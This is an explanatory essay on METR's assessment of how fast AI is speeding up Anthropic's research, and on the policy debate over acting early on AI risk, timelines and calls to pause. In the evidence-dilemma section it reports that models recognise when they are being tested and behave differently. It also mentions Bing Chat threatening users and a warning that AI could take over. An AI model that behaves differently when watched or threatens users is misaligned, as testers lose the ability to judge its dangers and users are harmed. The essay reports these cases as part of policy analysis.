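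Researchers may well be using AI to run less promising experiments than before. A reader commenting on Kwa's note said that AI lets people test more product ideas for less money, but they find good ones about as often as before. An Anthropic researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now try far more ideas. The skipped experiments were presumably the less promising ones, so eight times the code could bring much less than Kwa's 2.8-fold gain.

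OpenAI's own figures suggest less help from AI: a speed-up of only about 1.3 over an older model in its staff survey and, on Naam's reading, slow gains in reliability on real research tasks. OpenAI nonetheless says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

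From August 12 to October 29, 2026, a small team from METR examined whether Anthropic was really improving its models faster, and whether AI was the reason. thezvi quotes the team's summary of what it could see:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models;
- past data on how efficiently Anthropic trains its models, and the computing power it uses in each area;
- staff numbers, and records of which people had contributed which advances;
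- amounts of code written and of money spent on running AI agents;
- internal surveys and analyses, and about 15 interviews with key staff.

The scope of the interviews, agreed beforehand, excluded the most sensitive subjects, and Anthropic withheld a few pieces of information. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself and was not given the chance.

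The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Adding unreleased models substantially raised the estimate from the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model. Anthropic finished training three of them, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October. These newer models make a lasting change in pace more plausible. An outsider who saw only the public models might conclude that Anthropic made one big jump with Claude Mythos Preview and then returned to its old pace. Mowshowitz never believed that, but he calls it a valid argument on the public data.

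Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. They based this estimate on interviews and confidential data as well as the index, and it covers only well-specified tasks. The team members didn't fully agree, and said a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

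### How firm the doubling is

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the choice of models and the assumptions used to turn benchmark results into an index, both of which matter. The alternative results are in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) and in Brinsa.

| Estimate | Acceleration | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 (1.5–2.8) | METR |
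| Other assumptions about how the benchmarks measure difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 | Lorica; Brinsa |
| Models from other developers included | 1.4 | Lorica |
| Judgement of most of the team, on all the evidence | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) | METR |

The range from 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing how the analysis spreads tasks along the difficulty scale, and METR said that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. A value of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. Gregory Lewis's complaint about AI measurement applies here, because "twice as fast" means little unless a point at the top of the index represents the same improvement as a point lower down.

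The 1.4 figure gives sceptics a better argument. Other companies also use AI heavily in their research, so if AI were the main cause of Anthropic's faster progress, their progress should have sped up too. OpenAI's internal index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only slightly faster than the public trend. A defender can reply that METR saw internal records only at Anthropic, so the comparison probably omits other companies' newest models. Anthropic may also use AI better than its rivals, but neither reply fully explains the gap.

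METR itself warned that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later acceleration. If Anthropic's normal pace in those years was a third faster than the scores suggest, the acceleration falls from a factor of 1.9 to about 1.4.

Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, also report METR's caveat that the speed-up might exist only for work that a computer can grade, and not for "messy" tasks that are harder to define. Two weeks later, Kinniment and colleagues tested public models and found that they couldn't design useful AI evaluations. Other researchers can at least try to repeat these tests because the models are public. Choosing what to measure is part of AI research, so models that do it badly can't yet carry out the whole research process.

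METR also gave reasons why 1.9 might be too low. Some growth rates had risen further in recent months, AI was taking over more research tasks, and AECI had sometimes grown more slowly than the models' effects in the real world. The public evidence makes some acceleration at Anthropic likely, but its support for the figure of two is much weaker.

### How much of it AI caused

METR was confident that training compute hadn't caused the acceleration, because Anthropic hadn't been increasing it any faster than before. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, and that other causes played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the cause.

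An 80% share can be converted into a speed-up in more than one way. If AI supplies 80% of the extra pace in the 1.9 estimate, or 0.72 out of 0.9, then AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.72 times its old level. If removing AI would take away that 0.72, the company would still move at 1.18 times its old pace, so AI would be multiplying the pace by 1.9/1.18, or 1.6. Both results are close to the 1.7 that the AI Futures Project used. The uncertainty in the total matters far more, because if the true acceleration were 1.3, the first method would give AI a factor of only 1.24.

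Even a doubling is a stronger claim than it sounds, because part of the progress comes from growing computing power, which AI researchers don't speed up directly. If half of Anthropic's earlier progress came from better software and half from computing power that kept growing at the same rate, software progress would have to be 2.8 times as fast for total progress to reach 1.9 times its earlier rate. If λ is 0.5, that requires nearly eight times the research effort. METR wrote that a clear acceleration would be surprising for this kind of reason, and a sceptic can use the same arithmetic to doubt that one happened.

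Anthropic staff would find an eightfold gain easier to believe. In October, they reported a 12-fold gain in Slack polls that METR largely discounted, twice the figure they had given a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. But people voted by clicking an emoji, and speeding up one employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. The interviews are more informative about how AI helps. Staff said it mainly assists human researchers, with early signs that it will soon do more by itself.

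None of this establishes that the loop is self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the loop with a reproduction number, like the one used in epidemiology. Improvements compound from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1, and their effects die away if it is below 1. A company could pass 1 before anyone noticed an acceleration, or make very rapid progress while staying below it. A single doubling of pace, with more staff and better tools, is consistent with a number above or below 1.

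To tell them apart, METR would need to know what might hold progress back. It found no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power, experiments or data over the next 12 months. But its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as new details came in, and it said it wasn't confident in its latest view, so the finding is a poor basis for expecting the pace to double again.

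### The redactions

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR controlled its own conclusions and could say where the removed material had mattered. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal.

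thezvi takes the redactions to mean that METR has a stronger case than it was allowed to publish. That may be so, but METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine them. Evidence can be more informative than a benchmark chart and still leave the experts arguing.

METR's interests matter because readers have to take its word. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it free use of their models. METR depends on the companies' goodwill for such access. Anthropic also had interests at stake, as it was preparing to sell shares that month.

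METR's record suggests that it wasn't favouring Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found its conclusion inadequately supported. It said that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, and that the argument overlooked how far AI research might speed up before it was fully automated. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team also hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

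METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on the same day as its main assessment. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

The review revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Brinsa reports, the central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from other figures in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have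 been more informative than "less than two". The criticism is fair because nobody can measure the speedup precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2.

### How people responded

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, agreed with much of the assessment. In a post reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but thought it was difficult to say exactly by how much. He noted METR's view that AI can't yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training a model. He acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster.

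That defence is reasonable for technical methods but weaker for aggregate figures, such as how quickly software efficiency has grown, because a rival would learn little from them about how to achieve the same gains.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but said the project was her colleagues' work, thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. The forecaster Peter Wildeford pointed to the unreleased models and argued that outsiders who judge progress by public launches will miss the acceleration. Mowshowitz changed his forecasts only slightly, because he had already expected something similar. He wanted Congress to obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary.

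Lorica considered the central finding significant despite its wide range, but said it was unclear how well it applied to more complex real-world work. Tadepalli later replied, also disputing the size of AI's contribution.

McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the pace of progress within weeks, including where the company stands against its safety policy. Cunningham and colleagues had already listed the figures that would help outsiders most: how fast software efficiency is growing; how research spending is divided among people, data and different uses of computing; and what share of technical advances AI produces. They found no public data on how much computing power companies use to run AI systems as researchers. METR saw Anthropic's records on several of these figures, so the company could publish at least some of them without collecting new data.

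## Warning early or waiting for evidence

Anthropic may publish more of its records, but governments may have to decide what to do before they get the missing evidence. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI systems become more capable quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave society open to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

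More time doesn't necessarily bring better evidence. Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and behave differently, so testers could miss a dangerous ability before release. Little is known about whether companies' safety practices work, partly for lack of incident reports.

### The arithmetic of acting early

The simplest case for early action compares a small certain cost with a large possible loss. If C is the cost of preparing, L is the loss that preparation would avert and p is the chance that the danger is real, preparing pays when:

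p × L > C, or p > C/L

If spending $1 on preparation would avert a $50 loss, preparing is worthwhile whenever the chance of that loss is above 2%. In this example, someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is only 5% should still prepare. Safety researchers can therefore argue for action without claiming that short timelines are probable. In his Forethought essay, Ord compares a government to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The town will probably be fine, but the mayor would be irresponsible to plan only for that outcome.

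Sarma and colleagues describe a similar argument about dates. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, the harm could be severe. If governments prepare and it arrives in 2050, they will have hired technical staff and built testing facilities earlier than necessary, but both will still have been useful.

This comparison leaves out the option of waiting to learn more. Suppose a government could wait until the evidence settled whether the danger was real, and pay for preparation only if it was. Let q be the chance that a real danger strikes before then. Acting now costs C in every case, while waiting costs, on average:

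p × [q × L + (1 − q) × C]

With the same costs of 1 and 50, the table shows how large q must be before acting now becomes the cheaper choice.

| Chance that the danger is real (p) | Acting now is cheaper if q is above |
|---|---|
| 2% | 100% |
| 5% | 39% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 50% | 2% |

Someone who puts the danger at 5% can reasonably wait if the evidence will probably come before the danger does. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements soon ruled out an impact, while there were still years left to act. But by the time governments had proof that Covid would spread in their own countries as it had in Wuhan, they could no longer keep it out.

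Ord thinks AI resembles the second case, because the uncertainty probably won't be resolved until the events happen. If he's right, q is close to 1 and the threshold is again close to 2%. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly enough for people to see much of the trouble coming, so on their view q is low. Two people who agree on how likely a catastrophe is can therefore still disagree about whether to act now.

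### Objections to the arithmetic

Narayanan and Kapoor, as quoted by the AI Futures Project, reject the calculation because nobody can supply p. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from thousands of past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the deck. An AI catastrophe has no comparable record or precise model, so the published probabilities are personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude. For example, the 2023 survey gave a median chance of extinction of 5% in one format and about one in 15 million in another. The first answer is above the 2% threshold and the second is far below it, so the wording of the question would decide the policy.

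The AI Futures Project replies that forecasters also disagree about risks that everyone takes seriously. On Metaculus, the middle half of forecasts for the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 ranges from 16% to 40%. Two groups of skilled forecasters gave tenfold different estimates of the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war, and governments plan for one anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that AI will erode social trust, although nobody has a precise model of that.

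The reply shows that a government can't avoid the problem by refusing to give a number, because doing nothing is also a bet. But a tenfold disagreement is far smaller than the gap between 5% and one in 15 million. The AI Futures Project accepts that the AI case is harder and calls this a difference of degree, but the degree matters a great deal when the answer depends on whether the risk is above or below 2%.

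Both sides can also find precedents. In March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described a split over Covid between "growthers", who extrapolated the rise in cases, and "base-raters", who thought that the worst scenarios were unlikely because the world rarely changes so fast. The growthers were right. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that other alarms came to nothing, such as the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910. Covid shows that base-raters can be badly wrong, but we would need a list of all the alarms to know how often they are.

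Critics also think the calculation understates the downsides of acting. Sarma and colleagues describe several that are easy to overlook. Large companies can absorb compliance costs that would put a start-up out of business. Barriers to open-source development could leave a few companies with even more power, and badly drafted restrictions could weaken tools that people use for defence. Rules can also stop people from starting research, and nobody can count how much is lost this way.

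Preparation may also fail. If it has a chance e of working, the threshold becomes:

p > C / (e × L)

If preparing costs 5 instead of 1 and has a one-in-four chance of working, the threshold for acting rises from 2% to 40%. Someone who puts the danger at 10% should then support the cheap, reliable measure and oppose the expensive, doubtful one. "Acting early" covers both hiring a few inspectors and halting an industry, so the calculation has to be done separately for each measure.

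The same arithmetic could justify almost any policy. If a loss would be a million times greater than the burden of preventing it, a one-in-a-million chance of it is enough to make any extra safety measure seem worthwhile. It can also support the opposite policy. Common Dreams reports two common arguments against slowing down: that superintelligence could cure diseases and end scarcity, and that the United States can't let China build it first. Anyone who puts a large enough value on either goal can use the same formula to argue for going faster. When both sides have an enormous loss to avert, the result depends on the ratio of two unknown probabilities.

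Narayanan and Kapoor also argue, without relying on any number, that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This principle would count against requiring licences to develop AI models, but not against public funding for better defences. The AI Futures Project asks whether rules against AI bias would pass it. Many wouldn't, which suggests that the principle is too strict as it stands. It is still a reason to demand more evidence for a prohibition than for a research grant.

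### When asking for evidence becomes a delay

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that a government that demands too much evidence before acting will find evidence harder to get. They accept that evidence is valuable, but think the available evidence is skewed towards what companies choose to disclose and what researchers can easily measure. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. A good safety record can also mislead people about unprecedented disasters. The space shuttle Challenger had completed nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

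Casper and colleagues also point out that industries have long used calls for more research to put off regulation, in disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. They print three unlabelled quotations and ask readers to guess the subject of each. One comes from a doctor's testimony on tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against climate action, and one from members of Congress who opposed a Californian AI bill in 2024. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

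The similarity between the quotations doesn't make the members of Congress wrong. By 1965 large studies had already linked smoking to lung cancer, so the tobacco industry was asking for evidence that existed. Nobody has comparable data on an AI takeover. The ozone layer is a closer parallel. In 1974 chemists predicted that gases used in spray cans would damage it, and the United States banned most such uses in 1978, seven years before researchers reported the hole over Antarctica. But halting AI development would cost far more than that ban, which was fairly cheap because manufacturers had substitutes.

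Casper and colleagues distinguish "substantive" rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from less burdensome "process" rules, which limit how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule, while requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. Poor understanding of AI can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is also a reason to require the equivalent of labels sooner.

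They list 15 process measures that would produce evidence, including registration of the largest models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine as of February 2025, while the United Kingdom and the United States had each adopted one, a government institute for AI. Bengio and colleagues say several governments have since begun to introduce more.

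One complaint is that this would burden developers. Casper and colleagues point out that the leading companies have already promised to do the most demanding things on the list. That is a good answer for OpenAI or Google DeepMind, but a weaker one for a small company whose model happens to cross the threshold. Another fear is that disclosure will lead to stricter laws. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers.

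Casper and colleagues' main academic target was a 2024 essay in which Rishi Bommasani, Narayanan and 15 others argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues found the essay's four milestones, such as a taxonomy of risks, too vague for anyone to tell when they had been met. They also reported that five of the 17 authors, including a vice-president at Meta, had ties to companies that were not disclosed in the essay. Commercial interest is therefore a reason to scrutinise calls for patience as well as warnings.

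In July 2025 a slightly larger group, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025), published *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* in *Science*. They argue that policy should draw on evidence and also help to produce it. Beckwith (2025), in *Experts call for science- and evidence-based AI policy*, quotes their view that "policy should accelerate evidence generation" and notes that standards for credible evidence differ between areas of AI policy. Bommasani and colleagues want governments to treat expert disagreement about a risk as a reason to find out more. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* adds that governments could help scientists reach a consensus, including on what remains uncertain.

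On this point the two groups now want much the same thing, but they haven't settled how much evidence a government needs before it stops a company from training or releasing a model. Stopping a company this way is a highly committal policy, and the 2026 calls to slow down were mostly about such policies.

### Whether the warnings are hype

Some sceptics think that warnings about AI help companies advertise it. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's inflated claims and turns them into fears. For example, someone who warns that an advertising system can control people's minds is repeating the seller's claim that it works extremely well. Bender and Hanna make a similar argument in *The AI Con*. They group the people who promise superintelligence with the people who fear it, because both assume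 that the companies are on the way to building it.

A good test of the charge that people issue warnings for gain is to look at warnings that go against the speaker's own interests. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares that the New York Times valued at about $1.7 million. OpenAI later said it would let former staff keep their shares. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers. Christiano sits on the board of the foundation that controls OpenAI, and he now calls for a pause that would hurt OpenAI's business.

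Company warnings are harder to judge. Casper and colleagues describe standard legal advice that firms should avoid writing down the dangers of their products, because opponents can use the documents in court. A company that publishes a detailed account of its model's dangers therefore takes a legal risk that an ordinary advertiser would avoid. But a vague warning carries almost no risk. In late November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that people could lose control of it. In a post quoted by Common Dreams, Will Fithian pointed out that Wang never said Meta would slow down or that the government should step in.

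Marketing can't be the general explanation for the warnings, because some people made sacrifices to give them. The warnings could still be wrong, since people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs. Vinsel's criticism also still applies, because a critic can spread hype sincerely.

Vinsel objects mainly to the effects of a warning, and Sarma and colleagues give this objection some support. They note that forecasts that AI will arrive soon attract money and talent, which may speed its arrival. Moore's Law, an observation about how many components fit on a chip, became a target that the industry planned around. A sincere warning that superintelligence is a year away could encourage investors and rival governments in the same way. It could also bring about the regulation its author wants, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

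### The cost of missed dates

Safety researchers have their own reason to be careful with warnings. Ord worries that when a named year passes uneventfully, people will dismiss everyone who mentioned it. Giving up shares in a company may persuade people to listen to someone's warning, but it won't protect that person from being dismissed if the date is wrong, because it only shows that they believed the date.

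The problem would remain even if the warnings were perfectly calibrated. Suppose the true risk of a catastrophe is 10% a year. The chance of five years without one is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so a forecaster who was exactly right about the risk would probably look like an alarmist by then. Publishing the whole probability distribution helps a little, because readers can check how much of the probability fell in years that have already passed, but news reports usually give only a single year.

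Waiting can also damage a reputation. Forecasters who said that AI wouldn't soon solve major open problems in mathematics now have less credibility on the next question. But a government that acts on a false alarm wastes some money and trust, while one that ignores a true alarm may not get another chance to act. This difference favours warning early, as long as the warnings don't come so often that people stop listening.

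### Planning for a wide range of dates

Ord argues that people should plan for the whole range of dates the evidence allows. Before its November revision, Kokotajlo's forecast gave transformative AI a 28% chance of arriving in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. On that forecast, a planner who picked only the most likely term would have a 65% chance of being wrong.

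Preparing for an early arrival of transformative AI requires different work from preparing for a late one. If it arrives in 2028, the president will probably be the same as today, and the main companies and the technology will probably be similar. By 2035 there could be different leading companies, a strong Chinese chip industry, high unemployment or a war over Taiwan. Ord thinks governments do too little to prepare for an early arrival, while people who already work on AI safety may do too little work that takes years to produce results, such as founding a research field or training students.

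Ord estimates that writing a book and waiting for it to have an effect would take him about five years, and he gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving in that time. The book therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. It would keep much less if the AI Futures Project's November dates were right. Ord also notes that work done now may be worth more because so few people are doing it.

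Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use forecasts the way military planners use scenarios. (Language models wrote most of the study's first draft, and the researchers directed and checked them.) Planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They ask whether it is plausible and serious, and whether anyone is ready for it. The researchers also recommend tying each policy to its own kind of evidence. Security measures should respond to the capabilities models have demonstrated, even before release, while help for workers can respond to changes in jobs and wages. Governments would still have to build the benefit and retraining systems in advance, since that takes years.

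Sarma and colleagues favour actions that are useful on any timeline, which avoids much of the argument over probabilities. A government can hire inspectors, for example, without deciding whose forecast for 2027 is right. The approach offers little help with decisions that can't be hedged, such as whether to ban the training of a dangerous model. They acknowledge that under the shortest timelines, many of their preparations would come too late.

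### Where the camps agree

People's views on timelines are a poor guide to what they want governments to do. Gary Marcus doubts that language models will lead to AGI soon, but in 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on the most powerful models and told the US Senate that AI needed its own regulator. He thinks companies release unreliable systems too widely, and that this alone justifies government action. Fithian helped show that METR's time horizons treat unequal steps as equal, yet he wants companies to immediately stop training new frontier models while governments negotiate with China. Narayanan advised Bengio on the safety report, and Kapoor, Bommasani and Casper helped write it.

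*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in 2025, lists 11 points on which both sides agree. Its authors include Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*. It grew out of a workshop where participants spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none.

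They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrived, meaning systems that can learn, adapt and work on their own at least as well as top people, and that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept the second point because they don't expect strong AGI that soon. They think such a system needs long contact with the real world and can't come straight out of a laboratory.

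Some of the shared forecasts have held up poorly. All the authors thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the *AI 2027* team agreed "only barely", and may no longer agree after the November revision. They also expected that AI still wouldn't be able to make scientific discoveries independently in early 2029, but AI's work in mathematics this autumn makes that doubtful. Their benchmark forecast has held up better. They thought AI might match expert humans even on ARC-AGI-3 by 2027 or 2028.

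The policy agreements have lasted better because they never depended on a date. Everyone on the list wanted developers to be open about their safety measures, independent auditors to test models during training as well as after it, and the law to protect whistleblowers. They also thought that governments needed their own technical experts, that current AI systems should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres, and that a rapid gain in AI abilities would be dangerous if a company kept it secret. The AI Futures Project has called Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents".

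Narayanan and Kapoor oppose efforts to restrict advanced AI to a few people or organisations, because they think society becomes more resilient when many people can use it and build defences. The AI Futures Project thinks such defences won't work against a superintelligent system with the wrong aims, so it wants to prevent anyone from building superintelligence before researchers know how to control it.

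### The calls to slow down in 2026

By September 2026 some AI company leaders were calling for "pacing", which means limiting how quickly AI improves without necessarily stopping it. The term appears in the titles of an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", and an essay Amodei published on September 12, "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to the news agency ANI, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate their pace, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed unilaterally to the first proposal, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it.

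A sceptic will notice that Anthropic made its only immediate commitment on the least demanding item. Coordinating the pace would demand more, but a company that slowed down alone would mostly just lose customers to a rival, so waiting for others isn't proof of bad faith. The same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stronger bill that would ban the development of superintelligence, pause advanced AI until federal safety rules existed, and create a new government department to oversee the technology.

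After METR's report on Anthropic in November, the AI Futures Project called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. According to thezvi, Christiano said in an interview that AI could take over within six to 12 months. He wants a pause until researchers are much better at controlling AI systems and keeping them secure. He relies on judgement instead of a model, so sceptics have nothing specific to test, although his experience gives that judgement some weight.

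Zvi Mowshowitz shares much of the alarm but warned on thezvi that some people were starting to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline instead of a possibility. He thinks the general move towards earlier dates was right, but that many people were only catching up with evidence they should have acted on months before. Because small differences in an accelerating trend can move a date a long way, he wants plans that would work whether or not the crucial events came in 2027. He thinks superintelligence in 2027 is less likely than not, but he hasn't seen any plan that would make it likely to go well if someone built it then, and he sees that as a reason to buy time.

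Wang's post led to further calls for action. Sanders repeated his demand for a pause, and Representative Yassamin Ansari said it couldn't wait until 2027. Hinton had already said that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act.

Some opponents of a slowdown expect superintelligence and want its benefits sooner, or fear that China will get there first. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs a safety start-up, replied that China also worries about losing control and that it is too early to give up on diplomacy. That is plausible, but a pause would still need a way to check that both countries were complying.

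Others, such as the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, reject the premise. She wrote that "there is no risk superintelligence is coming" and that the danger is the people who control the technology. Her worry about surveillance and concentrated power doesn't depend on any timeline. It could support some of the same rules, but she would see a pause to prevent superintelligence as addressing the wrong problem.

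### Measures that don't depend on a date

Outside evaluation has the widest support, because it is useful whether progress is fast or slow. Sceptics mostly object to how it works in practice. Companies usually decide what evaluators can see and publish, as Anthropic did with METR. Bengio and colleagues note that expert teams looking for a model's weaknesses often miss faults, especially when their access is limited, so a clean result isn't proof of safety. A weak inspection could be worse than none if it reassures people who would otherwise stay cautious.

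Mandatory disclosure would let more people check a company's claims. To keep it from becoming a formality, Casper and colleagues suggest that courts could compare a company's safety documents with those of its competitors, which would give each company a reason to keep up with the best. None of the governments they examined had adopted this in February 2025. Companies fear that disclosure would reveal their methods or expose them to lawsuits. Critics of early regulation add that small developers would find it hardest to comply. Rules that apply only above a certain amount of computing power or spending would exempt most of them, although both are crude measures of danger.

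Agreeing on triggers in advance might settle the argument over timing, since a government or company would state now what it will do if a particular thing happens. AI companies call these "if-then" commitments, and 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Bengio and colleagues found that the frameworks cover different risks, define their thresholds differently and lead to different actions. Before a release, no established body checks the developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

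Sarma and colleagues recommend reviewing plans when AI systems reach certain thresholds, such as substantially automating more than 50% of AI research. But they warn against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and scored near the maximum on tests whose designers expected them to last for years, and policy barely changed. People also argue about what a threshold means once a model reaches it, as they did in November over whether Anthropic had crossed one in its own safety policy.

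The 50% trigger would have the same problem. Anthropic's index could reach 50% early in 2027, but it counts work that Claude leads, which isn't the same as work that AI has automated. A government that wanted to use the trigger would have to choose a definition and find someone outside the company to do the count before then.
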